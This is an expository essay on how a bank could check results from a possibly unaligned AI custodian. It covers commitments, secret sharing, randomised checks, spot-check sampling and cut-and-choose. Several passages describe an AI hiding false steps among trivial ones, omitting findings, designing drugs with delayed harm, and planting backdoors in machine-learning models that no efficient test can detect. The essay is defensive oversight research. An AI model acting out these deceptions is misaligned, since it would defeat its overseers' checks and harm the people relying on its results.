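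To open page 3, the custodian releases that page, its salt, and the two hashes h4 and h12. The checker computes h3 from the page and salt, then h34 from h3 and h4, then the root from h12 and h34. If the result matches the published root, page 3 has not changed since the commitment, and the checker has seen nothing of the other pages. Opening one page of a 1,024-page document requires releasing only ten hashes. Each page must have its own salt, because a rival who receives h4 could otherwise test guesses about page 4.

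Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) describes a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that the company made public in June 2026. Anthropic withheld the hashed document because it mentions other findings that were still secret, so readers could not check the published description against the commitment. With a Merkle tree, Anthropic could have opened every part except those mentions. A Merkle tree also lets a checker open pages at random.

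### Splitting the key among several holders

The third party's copy should be encrypted, and someone must then hold the key. A single holder can lose it, sell it or refuse to hand it over. In 1979 Adi Shamir published a way to split a key so that, for example, any three of five holders can rebuild it, but any two holders together learn nothing about it.

The method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola but two do not. Take a toy key, 12, and do all the arithmetic modulo 31, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 31. The person splitting the key picks two random numbers, say 5 and 3, and forms

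f(x) = 12 + 5x + 3x²

The key is f(0). Holder 1 receives f(1), holder 2 receives f(2), and so on, so the five shares are 20, 3, 23, 18 and 19. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key with the formula

key = 3 × f(1) − 3 × f(2) + f(3) = 60 − 9 + 23 = 74

and 74 leaves a remainder of 12. Other trios use different multipliers. Two holders who pool their shares are no closer to the key, because for each of the 31 possible keys exactly one curve of this form passes through it and their two points. Real keys are 256 bits long and need a much larger prime than 31, but the method is the same.

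Suppose that over the storage period each holder has a 5% chance of having their share stolen and a 5% chance of losing it, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Chance that thieves can open the file | Chance that nobody else can |
|---|---|---|
| One holder has the key | 5% | 5% |
| Five holders each have the whole key | 23% | 0.00003% |
| Any three of five holders can rebuild it | 0.12% | 0.12% |
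| All five holders must take part | 0.00003% | 23% |

Giving every holder a full copy of the key protects against loss but makes theft more likely, and requiring all five shares does the reverse. Requiring three of the five keeps both risks low. But these figures depend on the holders failing independently. If all five use the same storage software, and there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it exposes every share, the risk of theft rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. So the holders should use different equipment and answer to different employers. They also need several copies of the encrypted file, since the key is useless without it.

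A document can be exposed without a skilled thief. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) read a draft announcement of Claude Mythos in an unsecured, publicly searchable data store before Anthropic had announced the model. Although the draft was not in escrow, the same mistake by a sole custodian could expose an entire derivation. If the derivation were split among five holders, a mistake by one of them would expose only a share that is useless on its own.

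Splitting the key still exposes all of it to whoever splits it and whoever reassembles it, so both jobs belong on a computer with no network connection. A holder could also hand in a false share to block an opening. If the person splitting the key gives every holder a salted hash of each share, the group can identify the false one.

### Rules for release, time-locks and destruction

The release rules should name who can ask to open the derivation, what events justify opening it and who may read it. The derivation need not be made public when it is opened. If the bank disputes the result, for example, the holders might show it only to two cleared reviewers.

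Vague rules give the custodian room to delay. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined the ledger about three weeks after its launch. Garrity found that Anthropic's policy promised details after 90 days or once a patch was out, whichever came first, but elsewhere described a general wait of 45 days after a patch. Ten findings had already passed 90 days unopened. A custodian of a more dangerous derivation may have good reasons to extend a deadline, but the holders should decide whether to grant the extension.

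The rules must also cover documents the custodian never opens. A dishonest custodian could commit separately to "cipher B is secure" and "cipher B is broken", then open whichever turned out to be right. Anthropic's ledger offers some protection because the company never removes a hash, even when it withdraws a finding, so outsiders can count the withdrawals. But if a finding is withdrawn before it is opened, they see only the hash and a date, so they can't tell a harmless duplicate from an embarrassing mistake unless someone independent reads the withdrawn document.

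A *time-lock* replaces the holders with a long calculation. In the best-known kind, a computer repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed large number. Each squaring needs the previous result, so adding more computers does not help. In 1999 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest set such a puzzle, which was meant to take about 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing, and a team with specialised hardware needed only about two months. A time-lock is a poor way to store a hazardous derivation because its opening date depends on future hardware and it opens even if the danger has not passed.

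Destroying the key is sometimes safer than any release. If three of the five holders delete their shares, the remaining two can never rebuild it. But nobody can prove that no other copy exists, and destroying the key benefits a custodian whose derivation is faulty, since nobody can then open the commitment. The holders should decide, after reviewers have read the derivation.

### What a commitment proves

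Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote to their post that the hashed files "could be empty". A custodian can commit to a wrong derivation as easily as to a right one, so a commitment alone doesn't change the bank's odds. But it means later checks will test the document as it stood before anyone chose the questions.

The commitment date also needs independent evidence. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan* (2026) covers a flaw in the cryptography library Botan and gives March 28 as the date of commitment. The opened document includes a creation time of May 14, so computing its hash in March would have required predicting that timestamp to the second. Anthropic discloses that its commitment dates come from its own records and may be earlier than the hash.

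The earliest outside evidence came even later, on May 23, when Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, told a security mailing list about the new dashboard, which Anthropic had linked to on May 22. Botan's patch had come out on April 6, so the hash cannot show that Anthropic knew of the flaw before the fix. The report that Anthropic lists as sent to Botan's maintainers on March 27 is better evidence, because the maintainers can confirm when they received it. A bank should likewise date a commitment from the day an outsider recorded it.

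Outsiders have confirmed that several of the opened findings describe real flaws. The security firm Trail of Bits judged the OpenSC finding a true positive. An outside firm also confirmed a second wolfSSL flaw, described in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-87DJGDRB · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026). Claude and the firm rated its severity high, but the maintainer rated it low. Across the whole programme, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 (94.2%) of the 6,376 findings they reviewed by November. They did so by reproducing the flaws, which is a separate check from matching a hash.

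A commitment also cannot show that the custodian left nothing out. An AI could hand over a sound derivation about cipher A and omit the pages describing a worse weakness it found in cipher B. Such omissions are harder if software the AI does not control records its work as it happens and the whole record goes into escrow, though the record won't include anything the AI never wrote down.

### Sealed letters and encrypted proofs

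Scientists used escrow long before hash functions existed. The French Academy of Sciences accepts sealed letters, dates them and keeps them closed until the author or heirs ask for them or a century has passed. In November 1772 Antoine Lavoisier deposited a note reporting that sulphur and phosphorus gain weight when they burn. The Academy opened it the following year, and the finding helped found modern chemistry.

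Wolfgang Doeblin, a German-born refugee serving in the French army, sent the Academy a sealed notebook in February 1940. He killed himself that June as German troops closed in. The Academy opened the notebook in 2000 with his family's agreement. It contained a way of describing continuous random motion and a formula close to the one that Kiyosi Itô found independently and became famous for. The seal preserved the work and its date, but for sixty years nobody could use the work or check it for errors. A hazardous derivation in escrow has the same drawback, so the release rules should cover what happens if its author dies or a company closes.

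In the First Proof experiment of February 2026, eleven mathematicians contributed research problems to test AI systems and, as Scientific American reported, uploaded their own proofs in encrypted form. The organisers released the solutions on schedule about a week later, and anyone could then compare them with the AI attempts. That comparison did not settle whether an AI's proof was right, because a correct proof may take a different route from the mathematician's. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents an internal model's attempts at all ten problems, notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

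Encrypting a file does not always fix its contents. With some common ciphers, a cheat can construct one file that decrypts to two different texts under two different keys. Publishing a salted hash of the text alongside the encrypted file prevents this.

### Whether later opening deters an AI

A scientist who deposits a false proof risks a career when the Academy opens it. Deceit is a bad bet for anyone if

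chance of exposure × loss if exposed > gain from the deceit

Opening the escrow later may not deter an AI. If an unaligned AI wants the bank to adopt a flawed cipher this year, opening the escrow in five years would be too late to prevent that. The company may have retired the model by then, and it is unclear whether a model would care what happens to its successors. Readers of Christiano's scheme doubted that even a threat of destruction would deter an AI.

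Opening a derivation early does more to deter an AI from depositing a false one than harsh penalties do. If reviewers may open the derivation before the bank acts, exposure denies the AI what it wanted. Later openings are still worth having because, if one derivation proves flawed, everyone who relied on the same model's other results can be warned. They also put pressure on the people involved, since a company that deposits a derivation it knows to be false leaves dated evidence for a court.

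### Keeping the secret for decades

The cipher protecting an encrypted archive must stay secure for as long as the contents are dangerous. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a DES key in less than three days. If someone had used DES in 1977 to encrypt a document that had to stay secret for sixty years, as long as Doeblin's notebook stayed closed, the encryption would have failed 39 years early. Moving the archive to a newer cipher doesn't protect copies that have already been stolen, because a thief can keep the old file until its cipher can be broken.

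AI may shorten that wait. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude could find mathematical flaws in cryptographic algorithms, as well as mistakes in the software that uses them. The results published by July did not threaten archives. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack on the widely used cipher AES-128 applied to a version with seven of the full cipher's ten rounds of scrambling, and remained infeasible at realistic scale. The December weaknesses, in unnamed algorithms, are harder to judge.

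Commitments are easier to maintain than encrypted archives. If a hash function starts to look weak, the custodian can hash the same document with a stronger one and publish the new value before anyone breaks the old one. For the archive, the custodian can avoid ciphers by applying Shamir's method to the derivation instead of to a key. Each share is then as long as the document, so a 10-megabyte derivation needs five 10-megabyte shares, which are easy to store. No advance in mathematics or computing would help a thief with only two shares. The custodian should deliver the shares by hand, because sending them over an encrypted connection would make their secrecy depend on a cipher again.

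## Testing the result without its reasoning

The bank can't check a derivation that is locked in escrow, but it can often find out whether the result works by trying it. How much a successful trial shows depends on who chose the test and on whether someone could have built the result to pass it.

### Challenges that are hard to fake

If the custodian claims to have an attack on cipher A, the bank can ask for a demonstration. Someone at the bank generates a new random key on an offline computer, encrypts some text with it and sends the custodian the ciphertext. If the custodian returns the key, they could not plausibly have guessed it, because a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values. The bank must choose the key itself and guard it against theft, since a custodian who already had the key could return it without breaking the cipher.

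One success shows only that the attack works sometimes. Some attacks work only on certain keys, so the bank should set several challenges. If the custodian solves 30 out of 30, the bank can be 95% confident that the attack works on at least 90% of keys.

Mathematicians used such challenges centuries ago. In 1535 Niccolò Tartaglia solved thirty cubic equations set by a rival, Antonio Fior, and kept his method secret. Girolamo Cardano learned from the contest only that a method existed, and he tried to find it himself but failed. Tartaglia told him the method in 1539 after Cardano promised not to publish it, but Cardano published it in 1545.

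Adi Shamir gave a similar demonstration in 1989. DES scrambles each message in 16 rounds, and Coppersmith recounts that Shamir broke an eight-round version at a conference without explaining how. In 1990 Sean Murphy published the technique, differential cryptanalysis, in an attack on another cipher. Murphy may not have needed Shamir's hint, because a 1988 attack by Bert den Boer already contained some of the ideas.

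A demonstration reveals more about the method if the custodian needs special material for it. A custodian who used differential cryptanalysis would have to ask the bank to encipher thousands of pairs of messages with chosen differences, and anyone who knew the method would recognize it from the request. The time taken and the amount of data requested are also clues. To hide all of this, the bank and the custodian can run the attack and the cipher together inside a sealed computer that outputs only the recovered key, after a fixed delay.

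The custodian also has to guard against a dishonest checker, who could submit a stolen message as the "challenge" and have the custodian break it. To prevent this, the custodian can send a random number that the bank must include in the text before enciphering it. The custodian then releases the key only if the deciphered text contains that number, which a message stolen earlier would lack.

### Counting clean tests

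Challenges suit a claim that something can be done. If the AI instead delivers a program that must work every time, such as one that calculates fees on payments, the bank needs to know how often it fails. Suppose the program gives wrong answers on a fraction p of payments. The chance that it passes n randomly chosen tests is

(1 − p)^n

The bank can find the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

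| Clean random tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Google's 2026 proof about its hidden quantum circuits used 9,024 test inputs. By the same rule, if that many random tests all pass, the bound is about one in 3,000. If one test fails, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The 95% describes the testing procedure, not the probability that this particular program fails less than 1% of the time. That probability also depends on how plausible such a low failure rate was before the tests. The bank must also count every test. A program that fails on 1% of payments has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests, but if the custodian can privately run 20 batches of 300 and report only the best one, the chance of getting at least one batch without failures is 63%.

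The bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. Suppose 1% of the bank's payments are in foreign currencies. A random sample of 300 contains about three of them, and three tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 63% on that group. If those payments matter, the bank should test 300 of them separately. It should also repeat the tests when its customers' habits change.

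None of this protects the bank from a program built to misbehave on rare inputs. Suppose the program waives the fee whenever the payment's 128-bit reference number has one particular value. A computer trying a billion random reference numbers a second for a year would have about one chance in 10^22 of finding that value. The 3/n bound is still correct, because the true failure rate on random payments is tiny, but anyone who knows the value can avoid the fee on every payment.

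### Checks that catch any wrong answer

For some mathematical tasks, the bank can do better than estimate an average. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a fast way to check the product of two matrices, or grids of numbers, without redoing the multiplication. Suppose a custodian has a new method for multiplying matrices and withholds it because it would also speed up code-breaking. Matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The custodian says that the product is C, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50. The bank can check C as follows:

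1. Toss a coin for each column to get a list r of zeros and ones, say r = (1, 1).
2. Multiply B by r, which gives (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15).
3. Multiply A by that answer, which gives (11 + 30, 33 + 60) = (41, 93).
4. Multiply C by r, which gives (19 + 22, 43 + 51) = (41, 94).

The last two answers differ, so C is wrong. The list (0, 1) would also have exposed the error, while (1, 0) and (0, 0) would have missed it. In general, a wrong C passes one round at most half the time. If C has a wrong entry in some column, changing the coin toss for that column changes the mismatch in that entry's row, so at least one of the two tosses exposes it. After 20 rounds, the chance of missing the error is below one in a million.

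For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method needs 10^12 multiplications, and 20 rounds of Freivalds' check need about 6 × 10^9. The bank learns nothing from the check about how the custodian multiplied the matrices. The check's error rate is a soundness error because it holds for every wrong C, including one designed to deceive. The only condition is that the bank tosses the coins after the custodian delivers C, since a custodian who knew r in advance could construct a wrong C that passes.

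Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan extended this approach in 1989 with *program checkers*. A program checker tests a program's answer on one input, and can run the program on other inputs but doesn't examine its code. The checker almost always accepts the answer if the program is right on every input, and almost always rejects a wrong answer, even if the program is right on every other input.

One of their examples is a program that decides whether two networks of numbered points joined by lines, G and H, are the same network with different numbering. If the program answers "same", the checker uses further queries to work out which point in G corresponds to which in H, then compares the lines. If it answers "different", the checker picks G or H at random, randomly renumbers the points, and asks the program whether the result is the same network as G. If G and H do differ, a correct program answers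 yes for copies of G and no for copies of H. If they are really the same, their renumbered copies look alike, so the program's answer has only an even chance of matching the checker's pick. The chance of matching 20 picks in a row is again below one in a million.

*Self-correction*, which Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld described in 1990, gets right answers from a program that is sometimes wrong. It works when the answer to one question can be calculated from the answers to random ones. Suppose a program is meant to multiply a number by 7 and give the remainder after dividing by 31, but someone has rigged it to answer 0 for the input 5, where the right answer is 4. The bank draws a random number, say 9, and asks about 9 and 5 + 9 = 14 instead of 5. The program answers 1 and 5, and the bank subtracts the first from the second to get 4, the right answer for 5.

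Each of the two questions is random on its own, so a trap on one input is unlikely to affect either. If the program is wrong on 1% of inputs, one attempt fails at most 2% of the time, and the majority answer from 11 attempts is wrong less than once in 30 million. The bank should restart the program between questions, because a program that stored the first could detect that the two differ by 5.

Self-correction disables a trap without anyone having to find it. It works for matrix products, many cryptographic calculations and low-degree polynomials, where the answer for one input can be computed from the answers for random inputs. But no formula gives one loan applicant's creditworthiness from the answers about two randomly chosen people, so the method offers little for most of the judgements people want from AI.

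### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) also uses a loan decision as its main example. A bank pays an outside company to train a classifier, a program that approves or refuses loan applications. The bank tests it on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a *backdoor*, a hidden way to control the answer. By changing a few unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested, the company can get any application approved. It could then sell this service to applicants.

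The paper gives two main ways to build such a backdoor. The first uses a digital signature, a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The company adds a signature verifier to an ordinary classifier. The verifier checks whether the unimportant digits are a valid signature on the rest of the application and, if so, takes over the decision. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one application on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone who reads the code might still notice the verifier.

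The second construction hides the backdoor even from a bank that has the training data and every number inside the classifier. It applies to a simple type of network that passes its input through many randomly chosen cosine waves and then learns how much weight to give each one. The company runs the standard training procedure but replaces the random numbers with ones that have a secret pattern. Adding a secret value to an application then flips the sign of every wave, which reverses the decision. Telling the patterned numbers from random ones would require efficiently solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard, but nobody has proved it. However, anyone who sees one altered application next to the original can work out the secret value and use it on others.

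If these assumptions hold, no efficient test can reliably distinguish a clean classifier of this type from a backdoored one. Both are about equally likely to pass, so a pass does not change the bank's estimate of the chance of a backdoor. The result also undermines certificates of robustness, which guarantee that small changes to an input will not change the answer. A classifier that meets this guarantee can be indistinguishable from one that violates it on every input. But the theorem does not show that backdoors are common, and the second construction covers small networks with one hidden layer, not the large language models in use today.

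Goldwasser and colleagues consider several defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor:

- **Checking the training.** The company can prove that it followed an agreed procedure, with random numbers that the bank supplied. This costs the company far more work than training alone. It also suits a company that provides only computing power, and helps much less if the bank is relying on the company's expertise in designing the procedure.
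- **Further training.** The bank can continue training the classifier in the hope of disrupting the backdoor. The company can prevent this by rebuilding any network so that the usual training method leaves it unchanged.
- **Averaging.** The bank can add random noise to each application several times and average the decisions, so that small changes have little effect. This works only if the backdoor needs smaller changes than the noise covers. A company that knows the noise level can design for larger ones, and too much noise makes the classifier useless.

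A reply by Kaneko (2026), *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, narrows the danger for *poisoning*, in which the attacker plants the backdoor only through the labels on training examples. Kaneko proved that training which teaches a model a secret trigger rule is itself a way to learn that rule, so a defender who has the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the process and recover the rule. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fitted the proof. The attack and the defence both succeeded when the secret rule was simple, and both failed when it was cryptographically hard, because the model could not learn it.

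Even against poisoning, this defence needs examples of the trigger, which a bank may not have until after a theft. Kaneko does not refute the 2022 constructions, which plant the backdoor through the random numbers or by writing it directly into the network. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes another attack that writes the backdoor directly into the network and is provably undetectable under a hardness assumption. An AI that delivers a finished model can use these methods, so the bank would do better to ask for a program simple enough to prove correct, or to train its own model.

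### DES, where the hidden reason was a strength

DES and Dual EC both relied on published constants whose origin was secret. In DES, the constants fill eight tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. Outsiders could run the cipher and study the tables for patterns, but they did not know the designers' criteria for choosing the values.

*Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) describes how 42 experts from government, industry and universities examined DES in September 1976. One participant had analysed the cipher's tables and found no weakness, but thought that their structure might resemble one that could hide a trap door. The designer answered that 17 person-years of analysis had found none. The experts looked for an attack faster than trying every key, and found only a symmetry that saves somewhat less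 than half the work. Most accepted that the designers had chosen the tables to strengthen the cipher. The workshop favoured adopting DES while others kept testing it.

After differential cryptanalysis was published around 1990, outsiders could finally distinguish the DES tables from weaker ones. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, found that DES with random tables was very easy to break. One reordering of the eight original tables, with their entries unchanged, cut the number of chosen messages an attacker needed from 2^47 to about 2^38, a factor of roughly 500. Even changing a single entry could weaken the cipher. Designers who knew nothing about the attack would have been very unlikely to choose tables that resisted it so well.

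Coppersmith published the criteria in 1994, and anyone can check the tables against them. One criterion is that inputs differing in one bit produce outputs differing in at least two bits. The first table turns 000000 into 1110 and 000010 into 0100, which differ in two bits. A computer can check all 1,536 such pairs across the eight tables in an instant.

This explained why the tables looked odd, but it didn't prove that DES had no other hidden weakness. When Biham and Shamir asked whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack the design team had known, Coppersmith declined to answer. The flaw that later made DES unsafe, its 56-bit key, had been public since the 1970s. The key was short enough for the Electronic Frontier Foundation's 1998 machine to find by trying every possibility. Participants at the 1976 workshop had already argued over whether such a machine would cost $20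 million or $200 million.

### Dual EC, where the output could not reveal who held the key

Outsiders could also test the random number generator Dual EC, and they found it flawed. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian mathematician, showed that its output was biased, which let someone predict a bit about 0.1 percentage points more often than by guessing. A few hundred tests would miss so small a bias, and detecting it reliably by experiment takes nearly a million. In May two researchers in Eindhoven improved the attack and called the generator insecure. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), successor to the National Bureau of Standards, standardised the generator in June without fixing the bias. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the obvious repair, releasing far fewer bits at each step, would also have closed the back door, which nobody had yet publicly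 disclosed.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described that back door publicly in August 2007. The constants P and Q are points on an elliptic curve, a set of points that one can add together, so it makes sense to multiply a point by a whole number. The generator keeps a secret number s. At each step it does two things:

- It releases most of the first coordinate of s × Q as its random output.
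- It replaces s with the first coordinate of s × P.

Someone who knows a number d for which P = d × Q can reconstruct the point s × Q from the output by trying at most 65,536 values for the 16 bits the generator omits. Multiplying that point by d gives s × P, which contains the generator's next secret number. They can then predict all of its later output.

Such a number d exists for the standard's P and Q however their makers chose them, but computing it from the points alone is infeasible. Outsiders therefore could not test whether anyone knew d, since the constants and the generator's output could be the same either way. In 2007 NIST kept Dual EC in the standard, writing that it had "no evidence" that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would.

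In 2014 a group including Bernstein tested how much damage the back door could do. They replaced P and Q in commercial software with points for which they knew d, then attacked encrypted web connections. Using a small computing cluster, they recovered the generator's secret state in under three seconds for one RSA Security product and in about three hours for the harder of two Microsoft cases. The experiment proved that the back door worked for whoever knew d, but it could not show who that was. The group also found that an officially validated version of the OpenSSL library failed its own self-test whenever someone switched Dual EC on, so validation had missed even an ordinary bug.

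Evidence from outside the mathematics led to Dual EC's withdrawal. After press reports on Snowden's documents in September 2013, NIST (2013) strongly recommended that people stop using it. NIST (2014) removed it from the draft standard on 21 April 2014, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. The removal became final in June 2015. Nobody has published the number d for the original constants.

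A bank that receives an unexplained constant from an AI can insist on a value fixed by a public rule, as with the large prime. This is much easier than proving sabotage, and the bank does not have to wait for a leak. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) analyses an attacker who knows a secret weakness in some elliptic curves and wants one of them to become a standard. How much work the attacker must do depends on what the public will accept. If one curve in a million has the weakness, the attacker needs about a million acceptable candidates for a good chance of finding a weak one, so a rule that permits only one candidate leaves almost no chance of success.

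### Drugs and materials

A trial can establish that a drug works even if nobody knows why. Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained its main mechanism in 1971. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a dummy treatment, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who received which. If the treated group improves more than chance would explain, the drug is almost certainly the reason. The custodian should take no part in assigning patients or measuring their recovery.

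Such a trial is hard to run without giving away the drug's composition. In October 1846 William Morton demonstrated surgical anaesthesia in Boston with a liquid he called Letheon. It was ordinary ether, coloured and scented to disguise it, and doctors soon recognised the smell. A modern laboratory may be able to identify a drug from only a trace left in a vial or a patient's blood. Having a trusted laboratory keep the samples under guard and issue only signed results reduces this risk.

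The risk of sharing a sample depends on whether it reveals the dangerous part. If the danger is in how the drug is made, a sample may reveal little. But if the drug blocks a toxin by attaching to one spot on it, a sample could show a rival which spot to alter to make the drug stop working.

Trials also miss rare harms, for the same reason that random tests miss rare failures. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that no case will occur in a trial that gives it to 3,000 people. Delayed harms are even harder to detect. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage. In 1971, researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters, most of whom were by then in their teens or early twenties. A trial that ended at birth could not have found this, however many women took part. An unaligned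 AI that understood biology well enough could deliberately design a drug whose harm was delayed in this way.

Engineers can speed up the testing of some materials. To check whether cable insulation will last 50 years at 20°C, they can heat it to 80°C. By a common rule of thumb, each extra 10°C doubles the speed of ageing, so the test takes about nine months. But heat speeds up only some kinds of decay, so insulation that passes this test may still crack after years of sunlight.

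How much an untested long-term risk matters depends on the alternative. A patient about to die of botulism can reasonably accept an antitoxin even if nobody has studied its effects over twenty years. A health ministry deciding whether to give the same product to every healthy child should start with a small group, monitor them for years and keep an older treatment in stock.

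## Randomly opening parts of the derivation

Trials can't settle every claim. No set of sample messages will show that cipher B is secure, and a drug's delayed harm may take decades to appear. The checker can learn more by having reviewers read part of the derivation. In a *spot check*, reviewers read a few steps, drawn at random once the custodian can no longer change any of the document. The other steps stay secret.

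### Drawing and reading the steps

Suppose the derivation of a claim about cipher B has 10,000 steps. A spot check could work as follows:

1. The custodian numbers the steps, lists the earlier steps that each one relies on, and publishes a commitment to the whole document as the root of a Merkle tree.
2. The bank and the custodian each commit to a secret random number, and then both reveal their numbers. The sum determines which steps to open.
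3. The custodian opens those steps, along with the definitions they use and the conclusions of the steps they rely on.
4. Reviewers decide whether each opened step follows from those conclusions.

Neither side should control the draw, because the custodian could use it to avoid opening a false step and the checker could use it to ask for the most dangerous steps. If either side refuses to reveal its number for the draw after seeing the other's, the check has failed.

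If step 812 relies on steps 40 and 633, the reviewer reads the full argument for step 812 but only the conclusions of the other two, which they assume are true. The reviewer will miss a mistake in step 40 unless that step is also drawn. Reviewers also check that each opened step relies only on lower-numbered steps, because each step of a circular argument can look valid on its own. The custodian should always open the last step, because its conclusion has to match the claim the bank agreed on.

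An AI can hide a bad step among true but trivial ones. Five bad steps make up 5% of a 100-step derivation, but only 0.05% of one padded to 10,000 steps. Auditors have a similar problem with small invoices, so they often draw individual dollars at random instead of invoices, which makes a $10,000 invoice a hundred times as likely to be picked as a $100 one. The bank can likewise give a step a higher chance of being drawn if many later steps rely on it.

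### How many openings catch an error

Suppose D of the N steps are bad and reviewers open n of them. The first opening misses the bad steps with probability (N − D)/N. After a miss, N − 1 steps remain and D of them are still bad, so the second opening misses with probability (N − D − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying these n fractions gives the chance that every opening misses. When n is a small part of N, the fractions barely change, and the formula becomes

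chance of catching at least one bad step ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^n

where p = D/N is the share of bad steps. If 5% of steps are bad, 59 openings catch at least one with about 95% probability, because 0.95^59 is about 0.05.

If only one of a derivation's N steps is bad, opening n steps at random has a chance of exactly n/N of catching it. In a derivation of 10,000 steps, opening 500 gives a 5% chance of catching the bad step, and a 95% chance requires opening 9,500.

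| Bad steps among 10,000 | Chance that 500 openings catch one | Openings needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 100 | 99.4% | about 290 |
| 10 | 40% | about 2,600 |
| 1 | 5% | 9,500 |

The proof in the last row, which has one planted flaw, passes 500 openings 95% of the time. A bank that began 50% confident that the proof was sound would therefore be only 51% confident after a pass.

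These figures also assume that reviewers recognise every bad step they read. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a US standard on audit sampling, cautions that evaluating a sample covers only whether errors are proportionately included in it, not how the auditor treats them. If reviewers recognise half of the bad steps they read, the number of openings needed rises from 59 to 119. A planted flaw will probably be harder to recognise than an honest slip.

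### How much has to be false

Before choosing a sample size, the checker should work out how many bad steps would make the result wrong. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do a similar calculation when they look for missing nuclear material. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a Los Alamos National Laboratory training course, gives the example of a power station with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing about 5.2 kg of uranium-235. The agency wants to detect the loss of 75 kg, roughly enough for one bomb at that level of enrichment, so a thief would have to replace 15 assemblies with dummies. Inspectors who measure five assemblies at random have a 56% chance of finding a dummy, which meets the agency's goal of 50% for this material. The goal for plutonium and highly enriched uranium is 90%.

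If a thief needed only one assembly, five measurements would find the dummy 5% of the time, and inspectors would have to measure 50 to reach their goal. Someone writing a dishonest proof is like this thief, because one false step can be enough to reach a false conclusion.

A thief cannot avoid detection by taking a little from many items. In Geist's second example, 200 items contain about 5 kg each, and the inspectors plan six quick measurements, three finer ones and one very precise one. One very precise measurement is enough because a thief who took 75 kg evenly would remove 7.5% of every item, so measuring any one of them precisely would reveal the theft.

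Plain sampling therefore suits bulk work, such as a large data set. Suppose a custodian withholds 20,000 laboratory records behind a claim about an antitoxin. If it would take 1,000 false records to change the conclusion, opening 59 records at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If two false records could change it, checking the claim requires another method.

Sampling also suits long lists of separate findings, provided the sample is random. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic's dashboard listed 37,966 candidate software flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about 17%, and confirmed 94.2% of those. If those had been a random sample, a reader could infer that about 6% of the whole list were false alarms, give or take half a percentage point. But Anthropic puts the flaws it considers most severe first, so the rate among the other 31,590 could be quite different.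 Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* raises a similar objection to an earlier figure, an 89% agreement between contractors and the model on the severity of 198 flaws, because outsiders did not know how often the model had flagged sound code.

Financial auditors set their rules before drawing a sample. The federal audit manual from the US Congress's audit office (GAO, 2026) uses a basic sample of 45 items. If all 45 follow the procedure under test, the auditor can be 90% confident that fewer than 5% of all items break it. If one item fails, the manual generally doesn't allow a larger sample unless the auditor planned for it. When 5% of all items are bad, allowing 33 more items after a single failure would raise the chance of passing from 10% to 14%.

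### Opening most of many copies

In *cut-and-choose*, the custodian prepares many copies of something, the checker chooses which to open, and both rely on the unopened copies. The name comes from the way two children share a cake, where one cuts it and the other chooses a piece. If there are ten copies and the checker opens nine at random, a single bad copy has a one-in-ten chance of being the one left unopened.

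Cryptographers use this method with *garbled circuits*, scrambled programs that one party can run without learning the other party's secret input. Suppose the custodian has an attack on cipher A. A public testing program could take the attack as input and return "works" or "fails". The custodian scrambles this program and the bank runs it, so the bank sees only the result. A dishonest custodian might instead scramble a program that always returns "works".

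*Secure Computation Framework for Multiple Data Providers Against Malicious Adversaries* (2020) describes how to prevent this. The custodian commits to many scrambled copies of the public testing program, and the bank picks a random set to open. If those are correct, the bank runs the others and takes the majority answer. The opened copies don't reveal the attack, because the custodian enters it only into the copies that stay closed.

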